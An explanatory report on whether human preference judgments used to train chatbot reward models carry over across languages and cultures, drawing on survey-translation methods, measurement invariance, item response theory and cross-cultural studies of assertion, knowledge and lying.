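# Which human preference judgments survive translation and which depend on culture

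## Preference judgments, reward models and what it means to survive translation

A preference judgment is a person's choice of the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect many such judgments. For many requests, such as a story or comments on a draft, nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. They then use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among its outputs. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

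Most public collections of preference judgments are in English, but chatbot users speak hundreds of languages. A developer can translate the English judgments, train a reward model on them as they are and hope it works in other languages, or pay for new judgments in each language. The first two options are cheap, but how well they work depends on which choices people would make again in another language.

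### How people judge and how a reward model learns

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company Nvidia gathered about 40,000 preference judgments, some 8,000 of them in 13 languages other than English. Two different language models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and explained their rating in a sentence or two. Under the written guidelines, overall helpfulness came first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length could decide only between answers that tied on everything else. If a question was based on a mistake, annotators were generally supposed to favor the answer that addressed it.

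A preference judgment is partly taste and partly compliance with instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly contrasts preference data with the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that people judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry. So if annotators in 13 languages all put the correct answer first, some of that agreement may come from their shared guidelines.

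Data cleaning also helps to produce the dataset's high agreement. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations closest to one another. They discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, because that spread suggested an overly subjective task or an annotator who had missed something. This is sensible if the aim is a clean training signal, but it also removes some of the pairs on which readers of the same language really do disagree.

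Judgments can only reveal preferences about differences among the answers offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a grieving user who wants a reply that affirms a religious faith. If every candidate reply is secular, the dataset will not record that wish. For their own study, they therefore prepared three replies expressing different values for each of 60 everyday prompts, and added a fourth from an ordinary chatbot. Professional translators translated the sets into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among the replies. This is one of the few studies in which people in several countries judge the same answers.

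To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person picks A is about 0.73. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical case of the training, in which the developers took an open language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In the example above, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the person picks A. It is 1.31 when the person picks B, and training then pushes the two scores toward each other.

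Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. In multilingual data, the two answers in a pair share a prompt and nearly always a language, so the data don't show whether a Spanish answer with a score of 3 is better than an English answer with a score of 2. One can still compare the order of the answers to a prompt across languages and, with some care, the gaps between their scores. The gaps require care because a group that chooses more erratically will show smaller gaps on everything, whatever its members value.

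In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators of the English subsets mostly called one answer "better", whereas the combined judgments in the multilingual subset clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different contractor, may have been trained differently. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less to choose between the answers. The difference may therefore not reflect cultural reserve.

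### One draft, four replies

Suppose a user asks for comments on a draft talk that says the Berlin Wall fell in 1991. It fell in 1989. Here are four possible replies.

| | Catches the error | Misses the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | "The date is wrong. The Wall fell in 1989." | "The second paragraph is too long. Cut it." |
| Softened | "This reads well. You might want to check the date, as I think the Wall fell in 1989." | "This reads well. You might consider trimming the second paragraph a little." |

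Four replies make six pairs. Two pairs differ only in whether the reply catches the error, and two only in how it is phrased. The most interesting pair sets a blunt reply that catches the error against a softened one that misses it, because a reader has to give up either the correction or the courtesy. English readers sometimes choose courtesy or an air of confidence over the correction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represented factuality, and that annotators' detection of errors varied with how assertive an answer sounded.

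Suppose a translator puts the prompt and the four replies into another language, and native readers rank the replies. The translation may not preserve the meaning. If it does, the readers may still rank the replies in a different order. Even if the order is the same, their reasons may be different.

A phrase has both a literal meaning and a function in conversation. *Pragmatic failure revisited* (Shleykina, 2021) discusses the English greeting "How are you?", which has almost word-for-word equivalents in Polish and Russian. But the Russian "Kak dela?" is used mainly among people who are close and invites some elaboration, and a professor would rarely say it to a student at an examination. In a 1994 study by Jaworski, English speakers rated 46% of advanced Polish students' replies to the English greeting as less than "somewhat OK". When Shleykina repeated the test with 85 Russian students,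 only 8% of the replies were rated that low. The two studies differ in native language, period and rater training, so the drop has no single explanation. It does suggest that people can learn another language's conventions, and that a reader's reaction to a translated phrase depends on how much of the other language that reader has encountered.

"You might want to check the date" carries the same risk. In English it is a polite way to report an error, but translated word for word, it could sound as if the writer is unsure whether the date is wrong. A reader who then ranks a blunter version higher may be objecting to the apparent uncertainty rather than to the tact.

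The ranking alone cannot show which it was. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that reward models can predict which answer a judge will choose without giving any insight into why. Written reasons help somewhat. Movva and colleagues used software to extract recurring differences between answers, such as "uses emojis", and checked them against reasons that annotators had written down. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the differences present in the pair, compared with 33% for differences picked at random from those absent. But in Wang and colleagues' data, annotators explained their choices in English even when the answers were in Korean or Polish, so the reasons had already gone through a translation.

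### Weights and realizations

It helps to break a score into parts. A feature is a property on which answers can differ, such as correctness, softness or formality. A weight is how strongly a feature raises or lowers a group's preference for an answer. For a group g, write

r_g(answer) = w_g1 × f_1(answer) + w_g2 × f_2(answer) + …

where each f is the amount of a feature in the answer and each w is the group's weight on it. Say that catching the error counts 1 and missing it 0, and that a softened phrasing counts 1 and a blunt one 0. A group with a weight of 2 on catching and 0.5 on softness gives the softened catch 2.5, the blunt catch 2, the softened miss 0.5 and the blunt miss 0. It prefers the blunt catch to the softened miss with probability sigmoid(1.5), about 0.82.

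If the weight on catching stays at 2 and the weight on softness rises to 2.5, the softened miss scores 2.5 and the blunt catch still scores 2, so the group picks the blunt catch only 38% of the time. Its members care about correctness as much as before, but a developer who looked only at this pair would conclude that they care less. The developer would need the pairs with matched phrasing to see the mistake.

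A preference can therefore change between groups in two ways. The group may give the feature a different weight, or the feature may have a different realization, meaning the wording a language uses to express it. In the second case, two groups can care equally about softness but disagree about which sentences are soft. A good translator can fix a difference in realization by choosing words that have the same effect in the other language, but can't fix a difference in weight, because the readers have understood the reply and want something else.

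This report divides preferences into weights and realizations to sort the evidence. The division is not an established theory of preference, but each half has a precedent. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) write a person's reward as a sum of shared features, multiplied by that person's own weights. They tested the method mostly on simulated raters, so their results support the arithmetic but not any claim about cultures. In linguistics, Thomas (1983) distinguished between a speaker who picks the wrong form for the intended effect (pragmalinguistic failure) and one who misjudges what the situation calls for (sociopragmatic failure). This distinction is close to the one between realization and weight. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited* notes that Thomas and others found the line fuzzy in some situations, and the line between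 realization and weight will be fuzzy too.

The weighted sum is also a simplification because it assumes that each feature contributes independently. Bluntness, for example, may be welcome in a correct reply but grating in a wrong one. The weights can also depend on who is talking to whom.

### Language, country, culture and person

Mexicans and Spaniards need no translation between them but prefer different ways of making requests, so language is too coarse a label for a group. Indiana University's overview of research on Mexican Spanish describes a 1998 questionnaire study by Curcó that compared the two. The Mexicans preferred diminutives and questions such as "¿Nos da dos cafés?" (roughly, "Will you give us two coffees?"), while the Spaniards preferred imperatives.

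The overview's summary tends to suggest a difference in weight, with Mexicans more concerned than Spaniards to protect the other person's wish for approval. The same answers would also fit a difference in realization, if an imperative at a bar in Spain does not count as rude. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people how polite they find each request as well as which one they prefer. If both groups find the imperative equally curt but only one minds, the weight differs. Survey researchers have formal tests for whether such a rating means the same thing in both groups.

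Politeness norms also differ within a country. The same overview describes work by Schrader-Kniffki (2004) in the Mexican state of Oaxaca among people whose first language is Zapotec, an indigenous language, and whose second is Spanish. Among themselves they may refuse a request directly. With outsiders they consider a refusal too impolite, so they promise to do the thing whether or not they can, and other Spanish speakers then think they are untruthful. Norms differ among English speakers too. According to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), British speakers routinely use "please" to be polite, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one party has power over the other.

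Language, country, culture and the individual therefore need to be distinguished. Language is what the prompt and the answers are written in. Country is where the annotator lives or where a survey firm recruited them. Culture is a community's shared expectations about conduct, and it can be smaller than a country or cross several. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey, in *Cross-cultural and Intercultural Pragmatics*, observe that researchers often use culture as a stand-in for nationality. They report criticism of this practice and point to substantial variation between individuals and between situations within one culture.

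Preference datasets usually record the annotators' language but obscure other differences among them. The annotators of Wang and colleagues' multilingual subset included people in Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Bolivia, so a single weight fitted to the Spanish samples would average over whichever of these annotators judged them. *CARE* (2025) used native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most were international students and the five Japanese workers had also lived abroad, so their choices may differ from those of people who never left their home countries. Individuals within a group also vary. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists. A group's weight averages over such differences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points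 out that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference.

### A hypothesis to test

Here, a preference is shared if its weight has the same direction and a similar relative size in every group compared, and local if the direction or relative size changes with language, country or community. The definition uses relative size because erratic choosers' weights all shrink together. A natural starting hypothesis is that preferences for correct answers and against harmful ones are shared, while preferences about politeness, directness, humor and register (the variety of a language that suits a situation, from intimate to formal) are local.

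Even before translation, there are reasons to doubt both that harm avoidance holds across languages and that style preferences depend on culture. Movva and colleagues compared datasets that are largely in English. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, an English dataset from 2022, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. If harm avoidance can change direction between two groups of annotators who read the same language, it is not safe to assume that it holds across languages. Structured formatting, which looks like a matter of style, did well in nearly all the datasets, as did concrete, on-topic answers. Preferences for informality and jokes varied more, with Reddit users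 liking them and HH-RLHF annotators disliking them, but this difference probably comes from the setting in which people judged, since language cannot explain it.

For the four replies, the first half of the hypothesis fails if some group, given the same instructions, puts clearly less relative weight on catching the error than other groups do. The second half fails if every group gives softness the same weight when native writers, rather than translators, phrase both versions.

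## How survey researchers test whether a translated question still measures the same thing

Every two years the European Social Survey (ESS) asks people across Europe the same questions about values and politics in their own languages. When Austrians and Irish people answer differently, they may hold different opinions, or the German wording may mean something slightly different from the English. Survey researchers have spent decades learning to tell these apart. They try to get the translation right, then check statistically whether the answers are comparable. Anyone who translates preference judgments faces the same two tasks.

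### Translating a questionnaire

The European Social Survey (ESS) uses TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a procedure that the survey researcher Janet Harkness described in 2003. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) recommends that at least two translators living in the target country each translate the whole questionnaire independently from English into their mother tongue. Countries that share a language with a neighbor may instead split the questions between translators, because they will later compare their version with the neighbor's.

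The translators then meet a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design. They discuss every new or changed question, even those the translators agree on, because two people can choose the same poor wording. Dorer's rule of thumb is four or five questions an hour. If the group can't agree, an adjudicator who knows the subject and the survey decides.

Next, the team pretests the questionnaire on members of the target population and corrects it. The team documents the whole process. According to the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, the record includes the drafts, the comments the team exchanged and feedback from the pretest. A researcher who later finds an odd result in one country can check whether the translators had trouble with that question.

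The group discussion matters especially for tone. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, note that people who talk a draft through are more likely to notice a word in the wrong register than people who review it silently. They also describe surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health, where inconsistent translations of the answer "fair" produced different distributions of answers. In the usual English list, "fair" comes just above "poor", so healthier people would choose it if the translation were closer to "average".

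### What back-translation misses

An older check is back-translation. One translator puts the questionnaire into the target language, another puts it back into English, and the researcher compares the two English versions. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied it with 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, who translated or back-translated six essays between English and ten other languages. The method appeals to researchers because they don't have to read the target language, but this also means that nobody assesses the translation itself.

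Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples of back-translation from German into English. A question that mentioned charities' "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", revealing that the translator had used the German word for an election campaign. In another question, the translator used "depressiv" for "depressed", which sounds more clinical in German than "depressed" does in everyday English. The back-translator wrote "depressed", so the two English versions matched and the problem stayed hidden. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, as when "club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation" although the German translation was acceptable.

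*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared the official back-translation check of a European survey with native speakers' checks of the translations. Back-translation found some real problems, missed many others, and raised quite a few false alarms. People who compared the same pair of English texts disagreed about where the flaws were.

For preference judgments, the errors that back-translation misses are likely to be the ones that matter most. A literal translation can get politeness or register wrong and still pass the check, because its wording translates back so closely. German has a formal and an informal "you", for example, and both come back into English as "you". A word-for-word translation of "You might want to check the date" would also come back almost perfectly, however doubtful it sounded to native readers.

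### The measurement model

Even a good team can't establish by discussion that two groups' answers are comparable. For that, researchers need the answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument against giving human personality tests to chatbots, set out the standard model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the question is meant to measure, such as how much a person values tact. The loading is how far the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept reflects how easy the question is to agree with, whatever a person's trait. Error covers everything else. Measurement invariance means that people with the same trait have the same distribution of answers in every group:

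F(answer | trait, group) = F(answer | trait).

Researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they ask several questions about it and infer it from how the answers vary together. They fit a model of this pattern to all the groups at once, force more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups, and see how much worse it fits. *How Harmful are Survey Translations* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) explains the three usual levels of equality.

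| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | The general structure, but neither averages nor the strength of relationships with confidence |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as whether older people value tact more |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels of the trait |

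Suppose people in two countries value tact equally, with an average trait level of 3. A survey asks how far they agree that criticism should be tactful, and the loading is 1 in both languages. The intercept is 0.5 in English but 1.2 in the other language, because the translator chose a word closer to "not insulting", which is easier to agree with. The average answers are then 3.5 and 4.2, which would wrongly suggest that people in the second country value tact more.

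This mistake doesn't affect comparisons within each country. If older people exceed younger people by one unit of the trait, they score one point higher in both countries. An unequal loading would distort these comparisons too. With a loading of 0.5 in the second country, the same gap between old and young would appear there as only half a point.

Researchers can detect a bad translation by comparing it with other questions about the same trait. If two other questions about tact average 3.5 in both countries and only the third differs, the third question's translation is suspect, because a real difference in how much people value tact should have changed the answers to all three. But if something else raised the answers to all three equally in one country, researchers using the model would mistake it for a real difference.

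### How much difference translation makes

Davidov and De Beuckelaer tested psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used scale of human values. Respondents are given 21 short portraits, such as one of a person who likes to make his own decisions, and say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The data came from two rounds of the ESS, each with about 17,000 people, in ten countries or parts of countries where people answered in English, French, German or Dutch.

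The theory has ten values, but the answers did not separate all of them, so Davidov and De Beuckelaer had to merge several. They judged fit mainly by an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a common minimum. In the first round, the configural model scored 0.903. Requiring equal loadings for all questions lowered the index to 0.890, just below the minimum, but requiring them for only two questions per value gave 0.900, which they accepted as partial metric invariance. When they also required equal intercepts for only two questions per value, the index fell to 0.853. The second round gave almost the same figures.

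The cutoff of 0.90 is a convention, so the difference between 0.890 and 0.900 matters little, but the drop to 0.853 is more serious. It means that researchers can compare how a value relates to other variables in each country, but should not rank these countries by their average scores on that value. The conditions were favorable, since the countries were all in western Europe and the translators had followed Harkness's procedures.

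Countries that shared a language came closer to invariance than countries that did not. Davidov and De Beuckelaer also describe an earlier study of a multinational company's employees, by De Beuckelaer, Lievens and Swinnen (2007), which found equal intercepts across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but not in any comparison that mixed languages. Translation is an obvious possible explanation, but neither study isolates its effect, because countries that share a language tend to have other things in common too.

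A more direct test keeps the population the same and changes only the translation. In *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists each translate the same English questionnaire into German. They collected about 250 responses to each of the 32 versions. The average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. With samples of 250, some of that variation is chance, but national culture cannot explain it because all the versions were for German speakers.

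Some of the translators corrected a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. Their versions differed less from one another and gave results closer to those of the official translation. However, machine errors that they overlooked biased the results systematically. So if several people have corrected the same machine translation of a preference dataset, their agreement is weak evidence that the corrected translation is right.

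### Does a failed test rule out a comparison?

Some prominent users of international surveys think that methodologists overstate the importance of these failures. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, argue that a main cause is that response scales have a fixed top and bottom. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with an average of 3 can have a variance of up to 4, but a group with an average of 4.8 can have a variance of at most 0.76, because most people in it must answer 5. Answers to related questions may therefore be less strongly correlated in the second group, and the loadings will then differ even if everyone understands the questions identically. Welzel and colleagues would rather judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

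Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that models designed for answers in ordered categories deal with the problem at the ends of the scale. They also object that checking a measure against related constructs already assumes that it is comparable across countries. They further disagree with Welzel and colleagues about what a value score is. Answers should vary together if a single trait causes them all, but they need not if the researcher simply defines the score as the sum of its parts, as with a price index. Welzel and colleagues take the second view of values, which Meuleman and colleagues consider one of their mistakes.

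The main objection from Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) is the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. The tact example supports their objection. The bad translation added 0.7 to everyone's answer in one country, which doesn't change any correlation within that country. The measure would look valid there, but comparisons of its average with other countries' averages would still be wrong. In a further reply, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues maintain they have proved that non-invariance is an arithmetic artifact.

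Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not prove that people understood a question differently. That doesn't make the averages comparable, though, and Tsai and colleagues' experiment is a good reason to worry that they are not. How much this matters also depends on how the averages are used. Unrelated translation errors mostly add noise to a correlation across 40 countries, but a single error can produce the whole result when only two countries are compared. Comparisons of preference judgments between languages are usually of this second kind.

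### Testing one item at a time

Invariance can fail because of a few bad items, so researchers also look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups have the same level of an ability or trait but different chances of giving a particular answer. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores might be harder for Americans than for Indians who are equally good at arithmetic.

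Test designers usually look for it with item response theory. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty)).

This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that it compares a test-taker's ability with an item's difficulty instead of comparing the scores of two answers. The number a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. Discrimination roughly corresponds to a loading, and difficulty roughly corresponds to an intercept.

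In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this to AI benchmarks, with about 100 language models as the test-takers. For a benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, they measured how closely the languages agreed in ranking the problems, from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so random error alone does not explain the differences between languages. On a second benchmark, difficulty was more consistent across languages for science and medicine than for other subjects.

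Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked which of the remaining items still became easier or harder in translation. Within a language, the changes in difficulty were concentrated in particular items.

These test items had right answers, so the results are not direct evidence about human preferences. Translated benchmarks for reward models are closer to that. Still, if translation can change how well an arithmetic problem works as a test item, we should expect at least as much trouble when the item asks people to judge whether a remark is tactful.

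### Response styles and anchoring vignettes

Sometimes people in one group use the response scale differently from people in another, whatever the question. For example, if acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is more common in one country, it raises the answers to all the questions there. That kind of shift appears in the measurement model as a real difference.

A standard remedy for the habit of agreeing with any statement is to ask about the trait in both directions, for example whether criticism should be tactful and whether it should be blunt. If a person answers 4 out of 5 to both, the researcher reverses the second score to 2. The average is then 3, which cancels out the habit, but it is easy to mistake that 3 for a moderate opinion. Sühr and colleagues report that some chatbots choose the same option on both kinds of question, which gives them average personality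 scores that look human.

Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. It widens the gaps between answers, so where one person answers 2 and 4, another with the same opinions answers 1 and 5. Reversing the wording of half the questions doesn't remove this effect.

Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose people in country A rate their own directness at 3 on average and people in country B rate theirs at 4. Both groups also read about Marta, who waits until after a meeting to tell a colleague privately that a figure was wrong. People in A rate Marta at 2, and people in B rate her at 4. People in A therefore consider themselves more direct than Marta, while people in B consider themselves about as direct as she is, so the raw scores ranked the countries in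 the wrong order.

This works only if people apply the same standard to Marta as to themselves, and if the vignette describes the same degree of directness to everyone. The second condition is a problem for research on politeness. The vignette has to be translated, and if waiting until after the meeting is ordinary good manners in one country and a pointed gesture in the other, the vignette also needs its own invariance test.

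### From ratings to preference pairs

Pairwise choices avoid part of this problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a model of hate-speech ratings that subtracts a constant, the rater's severity, for every comment a rater scores. When one rater compares two comments, the constant cancels out. If one group marks every chatbot answer one point lower than another group does, that difference also cancels out, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores.

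A shift that affects only one of the two answers changes the comparison between them. If the translation makes a softened reply sound unsure, its score may fall from 4 to 2.5 while the blunt reply stays at 3. The softened reply would then win 38% of the time instead of 73%. This is differential item functioning in a preference pair. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models differed from human raters both in overall severity and in how they treated comments about particular groups of people. Pairwise comparison would remove only the difference in overall severity.

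Extreme responding also returns if annotators rate how much better one answer is than the other, as they did on Wang and colleagues' six-step scale. Asking them only to choose A or B avoids the problem but doesn't record how strong their preference is.

To find out whether a feature matters differently in two groups, one can fit a logistic regression to the choices. Let Δcatch be 1 if only answer A catches the factual error, −1 if only B does and 0 if they are alike on this. Define Δsoft in the same way for softened phrasing. Let G be 0 for English readers and 1 for the other group. Then

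log-odds(A preferred) = b₀ + b₁Δcatch + b₂Δsoft + G × (d₀ + d₁Δcatch + d₂Δsoft).

The term b₀ measures any habit of choosing the first answer, and d₀ measures how much that habit differs between the groups. The terms b₁ and b₂ are the English readers' weights. The test is whether d₁ and d₂, the interactions between group and feature, differ from zero. In the Berlin Wall example, one group had weights of 2 on catching the error and 0.5 on softness, and the other had 2 and 2.5. There d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 2, so the groups agree about the error but disagree about the softened phrasing.

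That disagreement could still come from either the weight or the realization. To separate them, a researcher can ask other native readers to rate how soft each reply sounds and use the difference between the two replies' ratings in place of Δsoft. If d₂ disappears, the groups care equally about softness and the translated phrase was less soft. If it remains, a difference in weight becomes more likely. Because the regression uses differences between ratings, it doesn't matter if one group rates everything as softer. The loadings must still be equal, so the test requires metric but not scalar invariance.

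Tsai and colleagues' results suggest the further precaution of using more than one translation of each reply. An interaction that appears with three independent translations is less likely to be caused by one phrase.

To call a preference shared, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference between groups would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the interaction falls within that limit in both directions. An estimate close to zero is not enough, because if d₂ is 0.3 with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.2, the groups might be the same or very different. Getting a narrow enough interval takes a lot of data, partly because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either weight when the two groups' estimates are equally precise. Pairs with an obvious winner reveal little about differences in weight, since a log-odds of 4 means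 that 98.2% of people choose the same answer and a log-odds of 5 means 99.3%. Pairs like the blunt correction against the courteous miss are much more informative.

### Why to compare ratios

The regression above ignores the fact that erratic choosers' weights all shrink together. Annotators may be erratic because they are tired, badly paid or working from unclear instructions. If s is the amount of noise in a group's choices, then

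P(A preferred) = sigmoid((w₁Δcatch + w₂Δsoft) / s).

The data determine only the ratio of each weight to the noise, w₁/s and w₂/s. Suppose a third group has the same preferences as the English readers but twice the noise. Its estimated weights will be 1 and 0.25 instead of 2 and 0.5. With enough data, both interactions will be statistically distinguishable from zero, and a careless analyst will conclude that this group cares less about both correctness and tact.

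The ratio of softness to catching the error is 0.25 in both groups, since the noise divides out. In the group that really values softness, the weights are 2.5 for softness and 2 for catching the error, so the ratio is 1.25, and noise alone could not have produced that change. To test this formally, researchers fit one set of weights to all the groups but let each group have its own noise parameter, s. If separate weights for each group fit clearly better, the groups differ in more than noise.

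A ratio becomes unstable when the weight in the denominator is near zero, so the reference should be a feature that every group cares about. Even then, a change in the ratio doesn't show which of the two weights moved. Including more features helps identify it. If the weights on correctness, completeness and clarity keep the same proportions across groups and only the weight on softness is out of line, the simplest explanation is that the weight on softness changed. Dhar and colleagues' anchor items rely on the same reasoning, which assumes that most of the features are stable.

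Disagreement within a group also shrinks its weights, mostly on the disputed feature. If half the group strongly likes softened replies and half strongly dislikes them, the average weight for softening is about zero and the ratio falls too, even though nobody in the group is indifferent. Detecting this requires estimating separate weights for each annotator, which takes many judgments from each person.

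## What different cultures expect of a truthful answer

Comparing how much weight different groups give to each feature of an answer requires a reference feature that every group cares about. Correctness is the obvious choice, since readers everywhere would probably rather be told that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 than in 1991. But most cross-cultural research on truthfulness is about slightly different questions, such as what a speaker may claim, what counts as knowledge or when a false statement is acceptable. It therefore supports a narrower shared preference than one for correct answers in general.

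### What a speaker may claim

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to make a claim. Some think the claim must be true, or that the speaker must know it. Others think good evidence is enough, and a few think sincere belief is enough. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, put the question to 1,091 people in the three countries, in their own languages.

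In the first experiment, participants read about Bob, who has good reason to think his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version he is right, and in the other Jill has switched to a German car. Participants said whether Bob, if asked, should say that Jill drives an American car. Among those who read the version in which he is wrong, 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese said yes. Whether Bob was right had a modest effect on the answers, but country had no significant effect.

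In the second experiment, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. In one version he has found the flight in the departure list, and in the other he has only a hunch. When he had read the list, at least 96% of participants in each country accepted his answer. When he had only a hunch, 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese accepted it. Country again had no significant effect.

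The three countries, then, shared a norm of having good reasons for what one says. Participants judged Bob by what he could have known, but someone comparing two chatbot answers wants to know which one is right. An annotator might excuse a chatbot that relied on an outdated source and still pick the other answer. Kneer's results are more directly relevant to guessing, because they suggest that readers in all three countries would object to an answer that had no basis.

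A nonsignificant effect of country also doesn't prove that the countries agree. Roughly 80 people per country read the false version of Bob's story, so the eight-point gap between Germany and Japan has a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 21 points. The second experiment is more convincing because the evidence had a much larger effect than any difference between countries could have had. Kneer cautions that it is too early to speak of a universal norm, because the study included no small-scale societies, whose norms can differ considerably from those of rich industrial countries.

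### What counts as knowledge

Suppose Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late coming home. He calls a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones. That patient is someone else, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul believes that his wife is in a hospital and has good reason to, but he is right only by luck. Most philosophers say that he does not know it. They call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who described two in 1963.

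In 2001 Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that most of their participants with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds disagreed with the philosophers, but they had only 23 people in each group. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues analyzed 2,230 responses to Paul's story from 24 sites, in 17 languages. They asked whether Paul knew his wife was hospitalized or only thought he knew. At 23 sites, roughly 70% to 90% said he only thought he knew. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too few to support a firm conclusion. Three quarters of the Nasa participants in Colombia, who belong to a non-industrialized society, agreed with the majority. This result fills a little of the gap in Kneer's study, although it concerns knowledge and not what one may say.

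The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Machery and colleagues asked whether Paul knew, yes or no, the answers varied widely, and most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that he did. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), an earlier comparison of four countries, suggests one reason. About two thirds of Bengali speakers said yes to the plain question, more than in the United States, Brazil or Japan, but they did not differ from the others when the question contrasted knowing with feeling that one knows. Machery and colleagues suspect the Bengali verb *jáná*, which does not always separate knowing from believing. That would make the Bengali result a difference in realization, but researchers who had asked only the plain question would have reported a difference between cultures.

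Both studies excluded people who thought the character's belief was unjustified, which left only 245 of 521 participants in the four-country study. This makes sense if the question is whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge, but it hides any disagreement about what counts as a good reason. Kneer's departure list and hunch are about as clear as examples of good and bad evidence can be. People who agree that a speaker needs good reasons could still disagree about whether an official statistic or a grandmother's advice is one.

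### False statements that people want to hear

People can also agree that a statement is false but disagree about whether someone should make it. In earlier experiments, most children in mainland China, Taiwan and Canada recognized that a child who denied having done a good deed was lying. Canadian children of every age thought the denial was bad. Older Chinese and Taiwanese children viewed it more favorably than younger ones did, and viewed a child who truthfully took the credit less favorably. Ma et al. (2026), in *When honesty meets modesty*, call such denials modesty-related lies, which they define as understating one's accomplishments relative to one's peers.

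Even adults can differ across cultures in what they call a lie. In *Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found that Canadian adults classed concealing one's own good deed as a lie, but Chinese adults did not. An instruction to "prefer the honest answer" might therefore mean different things to the two groups.

Suppose a user wants help replying to a colleague who praised them for organizing a fundraiser. One draft says "Thank you, it took me months" and the other says "It was nothing, really". Annotators in both countries can see that the second is untrue. If Chinese annotators choose it more often, a regression that records only whether a draft is accurate will give them a lower weight on correctness, even though they may care just as much that a chatbot gets the date the Berlin Wall fell right. To avoid this,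 developers should treat what a chatbot tells the user separately from what it drafts for the user to tell someone else.

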